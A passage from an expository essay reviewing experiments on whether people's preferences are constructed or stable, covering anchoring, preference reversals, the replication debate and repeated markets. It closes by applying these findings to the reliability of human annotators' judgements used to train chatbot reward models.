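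The rival reading is that people have a stable preference ordering that some response formats distort. The 1990 decomposition of preference reversals fits this quite well. Only about a tenth of the reversals involved circular choices, and most of the rest came from high prices for long shots, as one would expect if choices reflected the ordering and pricing distorted it.

Compatibility also distorts people's estimates of facts that don't depend on whether anyone asks. Slovic and colleagues gave 77 students the 1986 market value of twelve companies in dollars, along with each company's profit rank for 1987. Half of them predicted the 1987 market values in dollars, and the others predicted the companies' ranks by market value. Those who answered in dollars put Chevron above Dow Chemical on average, and those who answered in ranks did the reverse. The students may well have made up their estimates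 on the spot, but the question had a right answer, since Dow was worth $16.9 billion and Chevron $16.2 billion.

Lichtenstein and Slovic tried to talk 11 people out of their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three more did so after the experimenter described a "money pump", in which he sells them the long shot at their own price, swaps it for the safe bet they prefer, buys that back at their lower price, and starts again. Two refused to change anything. The experimenter pressed harder the longer people resisted, so the changes are weak evidence that people saw the reversal as a mistake. Removing an inconsistency also doesn't show that one of the original answers was right.

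The main difficulty for the rival reading, that people have a stable ordering of preferences, is finding a question format that doesn't distort the ordering. People's choices change with how the options are described and which other options are available. Even after people have adjusted two options until they value them equally, they favour the one that is better on the more important attribute when asked to choose. Someone who believes in a stable ordering therefore has to correct choices as well as stated prices, and these experiments provide no independent measure of the ordering to guide the corrections.

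The contingent weighting model is consistent both with people constructing preferences when asked and with their already having them. A person could have a real weight on money, α, which β distorts, or she could have no weight on money until she hears the question. The equations are the same in both cases. Query theory seems closer to construction, but a person's reasons for wanting a mug could be in her memory long before she names a price, in which case she would construct only the price when asked.

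Under any of these interpretations, someone who reverses her preference between two options still ranks many other pairs consistently. The person with α = 0.7 and β = 1 chose the safe bet but priced the long shot higher when the long shot's prize was $16. She would favour the safe bet in both formats if the prize were $10, and the long shot in both if it were $40. Her choices and prices conflict only for prizes between about $12.70 and $20.90. A proxy that matches her choices in that range must conflict with her prices, but her choices and prices agree outside it, so a proxy that ranks the bets differently there contradicts both.

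## Arbitrary valuations with a stable order

People can give consistent answers without having had a preference before the first one. They may choose the first answer more or less arbitrarily and then keep later ones in line with it. *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) reports six experiments in which people seem to do this.

### Social security numbers and the price of a keyboard

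The first experiment involved 55 MBA students in a market research class at MIT. Each student turned the last two digits of her social security number into a price, so 34 became $34. She said whether she would buy each of six products at that price, then wrote down the most she would pay for each. The number acted as an anchor, an irrelevant figure that may pull the answer towards itself.

The students had reason to answer honestly because some of them would have to buy something. If a student's stated maximum counted, the experimenters drew a price at random. She bought the product at that price if it was no higher than her maximum. A student who values a book at $20 but writes $30 will overpay if the price drawn is $25. If she writes $10, she may miss the chance to buy it for $15.

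Students with high numbers offered far more than students with low ones:

| Product | Average offer, lowest fifth of numbers | Average offer, highest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Design book | $12.82 | $30.00 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 |

Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above the trackball, and a similar share valued the rare wine above the average one. Someone who asked only students with low numbers about the keyboard and only students with high numbers about the trackball would get this order backwards.

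The order was less steady between categories. The lowest fifth offered slightly more for the chocolates than for the average wine, while the highest fifth offered about $7 more for the wine. (Each fifth contained only about 11 people, so this could be chance.)

### Prices for an unpleasant sound

The students might not have known what a keyboard costs and might have taken the anchor as a hint. Ariely and colleagues therefore used a high-pitched scream played over headphones, which has no market price and which people can sample beforehand.

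In the second experiment, 132 people, mostly MIT students, listened to 30 seconds of the sound. The experimenters asked some of them whether they would hypothetically listen again for 10 cents, asked others about 50 cents, and gave a third group no anchor. Everyone then named the least they would accept to hear the sound for 10, 30 and 60 seconds, three times for each length. Each time, a computer drew a random price, and anyone who had asked for less heard the sound and was paid that price.

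The 50-cent group asked for 59.6 cents on average, the 10-cent group for 39.8 cents, and the group without an anchor for 43.9 cents. People wanted more for longer sounds: 28.4 cents for 10 seconds, 48.7 for 30 and 66.3 for 60. The ratios between these prices were about the same in every group, so the 50-cent group asked for about 50% more than the 10-cent group at each duration.

Practice didn't remove the effect, since the gap between the groups showed no sign of closing over nine rounds. The 50-cent group asked for too much money in more of the rounds, so they heard fewer sounds than the 10-cent group (2.8 against 4.5) and earned less ($1.53 against $2.16).

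In the third experiment, the sounds were ten times as long, the payments were ten times as large, and the anchors came from the social security numbers of 90 students. Those with numbers above the median asked for $5.76 on average, and those below it for $3.55. Half the students priced the sounds from shortest to longest, and half from longest to shortest. Their opening prices were fairly close, with the first group asking $3.78 for 100 seconds and the second $5.16 for 600 seconds. Each group then adjusted from its opening price, so the first ended up asking $7.15 for 600 seconds and the second $2.01 for 100 seconds.

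In the fourth experiment, 53 students in groups of six to eight sold their listening time in auctions. The three lowest bidders in each group heard the sound and were paid the fourth-lowest bid. For a 60-second sound, bids averaged 67 cents after a 10-cent anchor and $2.11 after a $1 anchor. Over the rounds, the bids within each group converged on that group's own level. The average payment per sound was 8 cents in the low-anchor groups and 59 cents in the high-anchor groups.

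### A range of acceptable values and a first choice

Ariely and colleagues suggest that people have a range of acceptable prices for a thing rather than a single value. Suppose a student would pay somewhere between $5 and $30 for an average wine and between $10 and $50 for a rare one. She will refuse the average wine at $40 and accept it at $3. At $25, her range doesn't determine her answer, but she still has to give one.

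Say she agrees to buy the average wine for $25. This choice becomes a precedent. If the average wine is worth at least $25, the rare one must be worth more, so she will price both above $25 and the rare one higher. If she had refused the average wine at $25, she would have priced it below that, and her prices would have been lower but still higher for the rare wine than for the average one.

This is a version of the vague preference described earlier. The student already has limits on her price and constructs only the exact figure within them. Ariely and colleagues don't explain how people make the first choice or why an anchor influences it.

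Their fifth experiment tested whether people's first answer has a special influence on later ones. They played 44 students three different unpleasant sounds, with an anchor before each. Half the students got anchors of 10, 50 and 90 cents in that order, and the other half got them in reverse. If people treated the anchors as information about what the sounds were worth, the order shouldn't matter once everyone had seen all three. If the first answer set a precedent, students who started at 90 cents should still ask for more at the end, even though their latest anchor was 10 cents. They did ask for more, at 63.1 cents compared with 45.3 cents for the students who started at 10.

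The yes-or-no answers fit this account too. Before the students had named any price, 55% of those offered 10 cents and 73% of those offered 90 cents said they would listen, a difference that could be chance in groups this small. By the third sound, the figures were 41% and 82%. The students seemed to care much more about the amount once they had prices of their own to compare it with.

### How far an anchor reaches

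A precedent might affect everything a person values, or only their answers to questions that resemble the first one. At the end of the third experiment, students ranked five minutes of the sound against ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus or having a blood test. Those with higher anchors had asked for more money to hear the sound, but they didn't rank it as more annoying. In the fifth experiment, students chose between hearing the sound and having a finger squeezed in a vise. Of those who started with the low anchor, 72% chose the sound, compared with 64% of those who started with the high one. The difference was not statistically significant, though 44 people are too few to rule out a modest effect.

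In their sixth experiment, Ariely and colleagues tested whether valuations are still arbitrary when no money is involved. They asked 59 people whether they would rather drink a medium-sized cup of Gatorade mixed with vinegar or listen to the sound, for one minute in one group and three minutes in the other. Everyone then chose between drinks of three sizes and sounds of many lengths. On average, people first asked about one minute would listen for 82 seconds to avoid the drink, and people first asked about three minutes would listen for 162 seconds. Both groups would listen for longer to avoid a larger drink.

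An anchor can therefore change how people trade one bad experience against another, at least when the anchoring question is about that trade. A question about money and noise changes the price people put on noise, but has no detectable effect on whether they consider noise worse than a blood test.

This can make a person's prices contradict her ranking. Suppose two students both find the sound worse than a blood test, and both would want $4 to have the blood test. The one with the high social security number asks for $5.76 to hear the sound, which agrees with her ranking. The other asks for $3.55, which is less than she wants for the blood test, even though she finds the sound worse.

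### Paying for poetry or being paid

In all these experiments, people knew whether they liked the thing. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2005) asked in *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* whether even that could depend on the question. The title refers to the scene in Mark Twain's novel where Tom has to whitewash a fence and persuades his friends to pay for a turn at it.

The experimenters told 146 students at Berkeley that their professor, Ariely, would read from Walt Whitman's *Leaves of Grass* for 15 minutes. They asked half the students whether they would pay $2 to attend, and the other half whether they would attend if they received $2. Only 3% would pay, while 59% would attend for the money. When the experimenters then said that the reading would be free, 35% of the students first asked about paying wanted to know the time and place, compared with 8% of those first asked about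 being paid.

In a second experiment, at MIT, the experimenters used a price of $10 for ten minutes and then asked for prices for one, three and six minutes. Students in the first group offered money on average, while those in the second group wanted money, and both groups named larger amounts for longer readings. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the experimenters had asked the second group for the least they would accept, which left those students little room to say they would gladly pay.

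The third experiment fixed this problem. The students heard a minute of the poem, so they knew what they would be getting. Both questions were on the same page, and each student answered one or the other depending on whether their social security number ended in an odd or an even digit, so they could see that chance had decided which question they answered. Everyone then filled in the same list, which ran from receiving $10 to paying $10. Of those who had considered paying, 49% would attend for free, compared with 9% of those who had considered being paid.

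The average student in both groups disliked the prospect, and would have needed to be paid $1.13 in the first group and $4.46 in the second. The question turned a bad experience into a good one for a large minority of students, but not for the typical student. Ariely and colleagues chose the poetry reading because it was ambiguous, and they accept that some experiences are clearly good or clearly bad.

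### Attempts to repeat the results

Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, repeated the experiment on products with UCLA students, whose anchors came from a random number generator. When 79 students named selling prices (willingness to accept, or WTA), the correlation between anchor and price ranged from −0.11 to 0.21 across six products, and only one was significant. When 78 students named buying prices (willingness to pay, or WTP), all six correlations were close to zero. The correlations in the original experiment ranged from 0.32 to 0.52. Fudenberg and colleagues also found no anchoring when people priced lotteries.

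Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated the second experiment, on the sound, with 116 students in Bologna. The students asked for an average of 25.2 cents after a 50-cent anchor and 19.6 cents after a 10-cent anchor. The gap was 29%, compared with 50% in the original, and wasn't significant (p = 0.25). It was equal to 0.26 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.19 to 0.71). The original data no longer exist, which makes a closer comparison difficult.

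Maniadis and colleagues also explain why one surprising result should not persuade anyone much. Let π be the share of the hypotheses tested in a field that are true. If experiments detect a true effect 80% of the time and report a false one 5% of the time, the share of positive results that are true is:

0.8π / (0.8π + 0.05(1 − π))

If one hypothesis in ten is true, and each test has 80% power and a 5% false positive rate, a hypothesis is 64% likely to be true when a single team tests it and finds an effect. If ten teams test it and we hear only that at least one found an effect, the probability falls to 22%. If we hear that at least three did, it rises to 91%.

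Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson replied on Data Colada, their blog about research methods. In *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* (2013), they argue that the Bologna experiment was too noisy to distinguish no effect from a sizable one. Nearly half the prices were 10 cents or less, so they had little room to fall, and rounding to the nearest 5 cents would hide a difference between 3 cents and 6.

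They suggest measuring the anchor's effect against the effect of the sound's length. Lengthening the sound from 10 to 60 seconds raised prices by 134% in the original and 84% in Bologna. By this measure, the anchor's effect was almost the same in both, at 0.37 times the effect of length in the original and 0.34 times in Bologna. They also point out that all five of the original experiments on money prices gave p-values below 0.02, whereas selective reporting would tend to produce values just under 0.05.

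Later experiments sharpened the disagreement. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) reports three experiments on the prices that students would pay for products. Each extra dollar in the anchor raised the price by 19, 23 and 26 cents respectively. The first experiment found no detectable difference between anchors taken from students' social security numbers and anchors taken from numbered cards they drew. Across 30 products pooled from five experiments, including the original and the failed replication at UCLA, the correlation between anchor and price was 0.27.

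Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020), in *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, found almost nothing. In a preregistered experiment, 316 students in Amsterdam rolled a ten-sided die twice to set an anchor between €0 and €9.90, then named a selling price for a bottle of wine. Those with anchors in the upper half asked for €6.07 on average, and the rest for €5.79. Each extra euro in the anchor raised the price by about 2 cents, and the confidence interval stops at 14 cents, below all three of Yoon and colleagues' estimates. (One experiment used selling prices and the other buying prices, so the comparison is rough.)

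Ioannidis and colleagues think anchors work when people mistake them for information. In a small meta-analysis, they found a clear effect where people could have taken the anchor as a hint, and none where it was obviously random. But the only experiments they classed as obviously random were their own and those of Fudenberg and colleagues. They classed the numbered cards as a possible hint, because the students might have thought the cards were related to the real prices. Classing the cards as obviously random instead makes the pattern much less clear.

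Yoon and colleagues offer another explanation for part of the disagreement, which is that an anchor has more effect when it is a price people might plausibly pay. In their first experiment, about nine in ten people would pay less than $25 for a box of chocolates, so anchors of $25 and $75 both seem too high and may produce similar answers. The UCLA products had the least overlap between anchors and plausible prices, but this explains only a small part of the difference in results.

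*Anchoring in Economics*, by Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, is the broadest summary, a meta-analysis of 53 studies from 24 articles. The average correlation between anchor and price was 0.27, with a confidence interval from 0.19 to 0.34. It was 0.21 in the 23 studies with explicitly random anchors and 0.42 when the anchors had some relevance to the product. Paying people according to their answers made no discernible difference. Results varied across studies far more than chance would explain, and earlier studies tended to report larger effects.

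Correlations of 0.27 and 0.21 mean that the anchor accounts for about 7% and 4% of the variation in prices. The level of people's prices seems partly arbitrary, but much less so than the keyboard result suggests. If Ioannidis and colleagues are right, some of the remaining effect comes from people revising their estimates of a product's shop price, which needn't involve constructing a preference. That explanation fits the poetry experiment less well, since those students had heard a sample and could see why they got their question. But none of these teams repeated the poetry experiments.

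### What an anchor moves and what it leaves alone

The order of options within a category was the most stable result in these experiments. People valued the rare wine above the average one, and the keyboard above the trackball. They also responded to quantity in a consistent direction, asking for more money to hear a longer sound whatever the anchor.

But the direction of the order depends on whether people think the thing is good or bad. Students who offered to pay for a poetry reading and students who wanted to be paid both named larger sums for longer readings. The first group treated six minutes as better than one, while the second treated it as worse.

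The ratios between prices are less stable than their order. The anchor didn't affect the ratios in the second experiment, but in the third they depended on which sound students started with. Students who started with the shortest sound ended up asking 1.9 times as much for 600 seconds as for 100, while those who started with the longest asked 2.6 times as much.

Anchors most clearly move the absolute level of valuations. They can also move trade-offs between categories, as they did between the drink and the sound, although an anchor for one trade-off may leave others unchanged.

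### A tidy function with an arbitrary level

Imagine that a developer wants a proxy for how much people dislike the sound, and fits a function to the prices in the second experiment. One simple formula for the price in cents of a sound lasting t seconds is:

price = 8.7 × √t

It gives 27.5, 47.7 and 67.4 cents for the three lengths, each within about a cent of the average price people named. Since the ratios between prices were much the same in every group, the developer can fit each group separately by changing only the multiplier, which is about 10.9 for people with the 50-cent anchor and 7.3 for people with the 10-cent anchor.

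Suppose someone offers 60 cents for listening to 45 seconds of the sound. The first function puts the price at 73 cents and predicts a refusal, while the second puts it at 49 cents and predicts acceptance. Each prediction may be right for people who saw the corresponding anchor. If the developer had data from only one group, they could not tell from the fit that the multiplier came from a question about 10 or 50 cents.

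For the same reason, a sensible response to change is poor evidence of a latent preference. Ariely and colleagues credit the economist Gary Becker with pointing out that even people who buy at random will buy less of something when its price rises. Suppose shoppers each have $12 and spend a random share of it on apples. At $1 an apple they buy six on average, and at $2 they buy three. Their demand curve slopes downwards, as economic theory predicts, although none of them has any preference about apples.

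If we count the anchor as part of the elicitation procedure, a function fitted to one group can avoid a same-procedure miss but still make a cross-procedure miss about the 60-cent offer. A proxy that priced 60 seconds lower than 30 seconds would conflict with people's answers under either anchor.

A reward model for a chatbot only has to compare answers to the same prompt, so an arbitrary overall level in the ratings may do no harm. If an annotator's first rating makes all her later ratings one point higher, the differences between them stay the same. Arbitrary trade-offs don't cancel out. Suppose the first pair of piano answers sets how much thoroughness she will give up for encouragement, and she sticks to that rate afterwards. A reward model could then predict her later judgements very well, even though a different first pair might have led it to rank the dense plan and the encouraging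 answer the other way round.

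## Whether experience, familiarity and stakes settle preferences

An annotator whose first pair of piano answers fixed her taste for thoroughness might later lose it. Most people in the experiments so far were answering a strange question for the first time, for little or no money. With practice and something at stake, they might discover a preference they had all along, but people's answers can also become stable because they get used to giving them.

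### Discovery and shaping

The economist Charles Plott set out the discovered preference hypothesis in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). He thought that people come to understand what they want through "a process of reflection and practice", and that they reverse their preferences in experiments because they lack experience and motivation. On this view, people have a latent preference, and repetition, feedback and incentives remove the errors that keep them from acting on it.

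Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, in *Do anomalies disappear in repeated markets?*, tested this against a rival, the shaping hypothesis. It holds that people in a repeated market move their valuations towards cues such as the last market price, even when the price tells them nothing about what the thing is worth to them. One simple version is:

next ask = last ask + θ × (last price − last ask)

Here θ is between 0 and 1. If θ is 0.5, a seller who asked for £6 and saw a price of £4 will ask for £5 next time. If she had seen a price of £10, she would ask for £8.

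Suppose researchers randomly assign people to two separate markets, then give one market a cue suggesting a high price and the other a cue suggesting a low one. If people are discovering latent preferences, both markets should reach about the same price, since they contain similar people. If the markets are shaping people's valuations, the two markets can settle at different prices. Asking prices may converge within a market under either hypothesis, so a researcher who watches only one market can't tell which is right.

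Anyone who thinks people discover their preferences through market experience also has to explain how markets correct mistakes. The usual explanation is that mistakes leave people worse off, but only some do. Suppose a seller would be content with £4 but asks for £6. If the market price is £5, she misses a sale she would have liked and has a reason to ask for less. If the price is £8, she sells for £8 and her mistake costs her nothing.

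### Higher stakes

In 1973 Lichtenstein and Slovic offered their bets at a Las Vegas casino, where people gambled with their own money and still reversed their preferences. The economists Plott and David Grether suspected that the psychologists' results came from poor incentives, so in 1979 they repeated the experiment with and without real money. When people chose the safe bet, they priced the long shot higher 56% of the time without real money and 70% of the time with it.

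These were still modest sums. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive Biases*, raised the stakes a hundredfold, to more than a month's income. They gave 1,236 students in Nairobi tasks that reveal four well-known biases, including anchoring. With very high stakes, the students took 40% longer to respond but did only slightly better or no better.

Those tasks measured performance, so the results aren't direct evidence about preferences. But they count against the idea that people give biased answers because they aren't trying. If raising the stakes a hundredfold doesn't remove a bias in tasks with right answers, it is unlikely to do so when a person has only her own preference to consult.

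Taking money from people for being inconsistent works better. In *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007) describe experiments by Chu and Chu in which people who reversed their preferences had to make a cycle of losing trades. They soon stopped reversing, and this carried over to new pairs of bets. Other researchers found that people learned mainly to put lower prices on long shots.

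However, a person can avoid the losing trades either by lowering her price for the long shot or by starting to choose it. As with Lichtenstein and Slovic's money pump, her later consistency doesn't show which of her original answers was right.

### Repeated markets

James Cox and David Grether had people price bets in repeated auctions, and in 1996 reported that preference reversals became less lopsided and somewhat less frequent. In 2003 John List reported that the gap between selling and buying prices was smallest among the most experienced sports card traders. Both results look as if people were discovering preferences they already had.

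But List's traders had chosen their hobby, so the most experienced may have been different to begin with. He had also found a year earlier that even professional dealers sometimes valued a larger set of goods less than a smaller one.

Loomes and colleagues see a different problem with Cox and Grether's auctions, in which the second-lowest ask set the price. Most sellers in such an auction see a price below their own ask, so if prices shape valuations, their asks will fall. Asks for long shots can fall further than asks for safe bets, so reversals become rarer even if sellers haven't learned anything about their own preferences. Sellers in Cox and Grether's auctions did move their asks with earlier prices.

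Jack Knetsch and two colleagues ran repeated auctions for coffee mugs in groups of ten, using either a second-price or a ninth-price rule. Under the second-price rule, buying prices rose and selling prices fell with repetition, so the gap between them closed. Under the ninth-price rule, the reverse happened and the gap widened. If people had been discovering what a mug was worth to them, the gap shouldn't have depended on which bid set the price.

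Loomes and colleagues therefore used auctions in which the middle bid sets the price, so that shaping has no built-in tendency to raise or lower bids. Their 175 participants bought and sold two bets over six rounds each, then chose between them. The safe bet offered a 0.81 chance of £4, and the long shot offered a 0.19 chance of £18.

The gap between selling and buying prices shrank, as the discovery hypothesis predicts. By the sixth round, the difference between market prices for selling and buying was no longer significant for either bet. Preference reversals lasted much better:

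| | Chose safe bet, priced long shot higher | Chose long shot, priced safe bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| Selling, round 1 | 49 people | 10 people |
| Selling, round 6 | 42 | 19 |
| Buying, round 1 | 39 | 10 |
| Buying, round 6 | 41 | 12 |

Total reversals in selling rose from 59 to 61. The selling pattern became less lopsided, but the buying pattern hardly changed. A market may therefore bring a person's buying and selling prices together without making either consistent with her choices.

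Strictly, the discovery hypothesis applies to market prices, because a market corrects only people whose valuations are close to the price. There were too few reversals in market prices for a useful test. Even so, the long shot's selling price fell from 1.62 times the safe bet's to 1.27 times, while the ratio of buying prices was 1.27 in both rounds.

### Markets with different starting points

Tufano (2008), in *Are ‘True’ Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?*, ran 32 separate markets with 200 people, who named the lowest payment they would accept to drink 60 ml of vinegar mixed with Lucozade. They had all tasted the mixture, and those who sold in a round drank it at once, so they learned about the drink as well as the price. Tufano used anchors to try to give the markets different starting points, but the anchors had no significant effect.

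Asks still diverged between markets. In the first round, differences between markets accounted for 17% of the variation in asks, about what dividing 200 people into 32 groups at random would produce. By the sixth round they accounted for 57%, partly because people within each market had come to agree and partly because the variation between markets (the sum of squares) had tripled. The markets differed only by chance at the start, and people in each one drifted towards their own market's price.

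Tufano estimates θ at 0.77, which would mean that people closed about three quarters of the distance to the last price in each round. The estimate may be too high, because someone who asks for an unusually large sum by accident will tend to ask for less next time, whatever price she sees.

Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009), in *Market experience eliminates some anomalies—and creates new ones*, looked for such a drift in two experiments on preference reversals but, by Tufano's account, found no significant evidence that irrelevant prices shifted people's bids.

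Isoni, Brooks and colleagues (2016), in *Do markets reveal preferences or shape them?*, managed to make people start with different asks. Their 204 participants sold lotteries over eight rounds, again with the middle ask as the price. One lottery offered a 95% chance of £1 and a 5% chance of £50. Before the first round, people predicted the price in another group by picking from a list of ranges. The middle range was £10 to £14.90 on one list and £3.10 to £4 on the other. People who saw the higher list asked for more in the first round, before trading could have corrected their asks.

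In a second part of the experiment, some people owned a poor lottery worth £3.40 on average, and others owned a good one worth £12.60. Isoni and colleagues mixed them in the same markets, so that the price always fell between £7 and £9. Owners of the poor lottery nearly always sold for far more than it was worth, so they lost nothing by asking too much. Their average asking price rose from £4.64 to £5.67, while in ordinary markets for the same lottery the average fell from £4.25 to £3.83. Owners of the good lottery lowered their asking prices.

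The researchers then moved these people into markets where everyone owned the same lottery, so that asking too much or too little could again cost them money. The average prices were:

| Market | Round 1 | Round 8 |
|---|---|---|
| £1 or £50 lottery, high list | £10.19 | £6.33 |
| £1 or £50 lottery, low list | £6.90 | £4.38 |
| Poor lottery, after seeing high prices | £5.53 | £4.42 |
| Poor lottery, ordinary market | £4.15 | £3.68 |
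| Good lottery, after seeing low prices | £10.55 | £10.33 |
| Good lottery, ordinary market | £11.46 | £10.93 |

For all three lotteries, the gap between the high-list and low-list prices narrowed but did not close. For the £50 lottery, the average high-list price was 48% above the low-list price in the first round and 45% above it in the last. With medians, the gap fell from 59% to 36%. People had seen the lists again just before the last round, but the difference was also significant in the seventh. The remaining differences for the other two lotteries are weaker evidence because they are significant only on one-sided tests.

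These results don't fit either hypothesis in its pure form. If people had exact latent values, the prices should have converged, but it is hard to see why the market made the more extreme asks less extreme if people had no preferences at all. Owners of the poor lottery even lowered their asks on hearing that they were joining a new group, before they had seen any new price.

Isoni and colleagues suggest, much as Ariely and colleagues did, that each person has a range of acceptable values. Suppose a seller is sure a lottery is worth between £3 and £5 to her. If she asks for £7 and misses a sale at £6, she knows she has made a mistake, but if she asks for £4.80 and misses a sale at £4, she can't tell whether she has. A market can push her back into her range, but where she ends up within it depends on the prices she happened to see.

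Someone who thinks people discover their preferences through experience could object that eight rounds are too few. Isoni and colleagues extrapolated from their data and estimated that the high-list and low-list prices would eventually settle at £6.35 and £4.75, though the difference is significant only at the 10% level. They also didn't play out the lotteries until the end of the experiment, so people learned about prices but not what it is like to own such a lottery.

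### Familiarity with a new kind of thing

Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, studied people getting to know something unfamiliar. They gave 84 students 20 encounters with annoying sounds, which differed in loudness, length and the points a listener earned. Some students only read descriptions, and others also heard the sounds. A third group chose between two sounds when one was clearly better, and a fourth had to make trade-offs. Everyone then made 45 choices among ten new sounds and rated all ten.

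Overall, the groups didn't differ significantly in how often their choices contradicted their ratings. But the first three groups contradicted themselves less as they went on, while the group that had started with hard choices showed no significant trend. Hoeffler and Ariely conclude that hard choices had stabilized preferences fastest. Yet students who had started with easy choices were more confident, expressing much stronger preferences than those who had started with hard ones, so a person's confidence is a poor guide to whether her preference has settled.

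In another of their experiments, 39 students made 12 choices, each among three microwave ovens, and then rated the ovens. In 60% of the first six choices and 49% of the last six, they picked an oven that they later rated lower than one of the alternatives. The first figure is close to the two thirds expected from random picks. The students also chose faster as they went on, and became surer of how much price, power and capacity mattered to them.

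The improvement is hard to interpret because the ratings came last. If a student's taste kept changing during the session, her later choices would still agree better with the ratings, because she made them just before rating. If her taste did settle, it may have settled on weights she had made up in the first few choices. Hoeffler and Ariely allow that choosing may make people construct their preferences more consistently, rather than remove the need to construct them.

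They also distinguish settling a taste from acquiring one. Many people start with light, sweet beers and later prefer bitter ones. Their ideal balance of bitterness and sweetness has changed, so they aren't just getting better at weighing the two.

### Preferences for things nobody has tried

In *Will I Like a "Medium" Pillow?* (2008), Itamar Simonson accepts that context affects many choices, but argues that people also have inherent preferences, including for things they have never tried and things that nobody has invented yet. On this view, some people were always going to like bitter beer, and the right product reveals such a preference without creating it. He thinks researchers have overstated how much people construct their preferences, partly because they study choices between options that are set up to be hard to compare.

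James Bettman, Mary Frances Luce and John Payne replied that a preference can be constructed and still be stable. Someone may work out what she likes in a pillow the first time she buys one, remember it, and buy the same kind for 30 years. Simonson would expect this loyalty, but it would look the same if she had simply come to like the first pillow she tried.

Telling the two apart would require starting people on different pillows. If people mostly end up with the same kind whether they started on soft or firm ones, the starting pillow can't explain which kind they settled on. An inherent preference is then a good explanation, although it may only be a disposition to come to like firm pillows after enough nights on them.

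People's valuations can converge even if their preferences haven't settled. If Isoni and colleagues had merged their high-list and low-list markets, everyone would have seen the same prices, and shaping alone could have brought their asks together. For convergence to be good evidence of settled preferences, people need to start from different points and then learn about the thing itself, without seeing one another's answers or a common price. Failure to converge is also limited evidence that preferences are unsettled, since two groups may disagree about prices of £4 and £5 but both reject a price of £20.

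### Annotators who judge a text once

An annotator may be paid little to compare two answers on a subject that is new to her, and never hear what became of either. She also doesn't have to act on the answers she judges, which might be piano practice plans. On Plott's account, we should least expect to see a latent preference under these conditions, because she has had no practice at such choices, little incentive and no feedback.

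The developer could pay her more, but the evidence on stakes suggests that she would mainly take longer. They could also tell her how often she agrees with other annotators. That would probably make her agree with them more often, but the majority's answer might shape her judgements, as a market price can, rather than help her discover her own. Telling her whether learners stuck to the plan would be more useful, because she would learn something about the answers themselves.

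Suppose the developer randomly splits annotators into two groups. One group starts with pairs in which the more thorough answer is clearly better, and the other with pairs in which the more encouraging answer is clearly better. Both groups then work through the same long series of pairs, and are told how learners fare but not what other annotators choose. Early on, 70% of the first group and 40% of the second prefer the dense plan (A) to the encouraging answer (B). If both figures later converge to about 55%, the starting pairs no longer affect the preference, and the developer has some reason to think that the annotators have discovered something rather than constructed it.

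If the two groups stay at 70% and 40%, practice hasn't removed the effect of the starting pairs. It may still have made each group's judgements less noisy, and so easier for a reward model to predict. But a model trained on the first group would rank A above B, and one trained on the second would do the reverse.

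## What the judgements used to train reward models contain

Asking the same person the same question twice is a simpler check than splitting annotators into groups. Philip Converse did this with political questions in a 1964 study. On several issues, people's answers were so weakly related to those they had given months earlier that many seemed to be answering at random. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People with no opinion give one anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

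Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the judgements used to train reward models often have the same problem. They say developers have worked hard on how to combine annotators' answers but have hardly asked whether those answers are preferences.

### The same pair three days later

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to questions they had really put to ChatGPT. One answer drew on facts about them and the other didn't. Ten people judged 75 pairs again three days later, and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better", though with so few pairs the difference could be chance. (They could also call the answers about the same, so some of the changes may be small.)

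Two accounts are consistent with people giving the same answer twice 68% of the time. They may have a weak preference on every pair and pick their favourite 80% of the time, which gives 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Or they may have a firm preference on 36% of the pairs and choose at random on the rest, which gives 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68. Asking the same question twice can't show which account is right. On the second account, nearly two thirds of the judgements are non-attitudes, and a developer would do well to drop them if it could identify them.

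### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues propose sorting annotators' responses into four categories, each of which calls for different treatment:

- Non-attitude: the annotator has no preference and answers because the task demands it. Developers should exclude these responses or give them less weight.
- Constructed preference: it carries some information about what she cares about, but may not hold in another context. Developers should improve the question and interpret the response with caution.
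- Measurement artefact: the response comes from a fault in the process, such as a misread task. Developers should fix the task or screen the annotators.
- Genuine preference: she has a real attitude, though perhaps not a fully formed one. Developers can train on it.

A developer can sort the responses by repeating an item later, rewording it, reversing the order of the answers, or asking about other items that involve the same value. Ghafouri and colleagues treat an answer that changes over time as a sign of a non-attitude, and one that changes with the wording as a sign of a constructed preference.

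These tests miss differences in interpretation. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, and both may be perfectly consistent. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found something similar when annotators rated how alike two answers were. Each annotator gave stable ratings when shown a pair again in reverse order, but annotators agreed only modestly with one another about similarity of meaning (0.33 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

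The tests also can't distinguish a preference that existed before the question was asked from one that a person constructs the same way each time they are asked, so "genuine" here means little more than "stable".

### Identical answers with different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues applied the tests to two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' answers on a 100-point scale. The researchers paired scores that the same annotator had given to answers to nearly identical prompts, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. Of 683 pairs, 136 (19.9%) were inconsistent.

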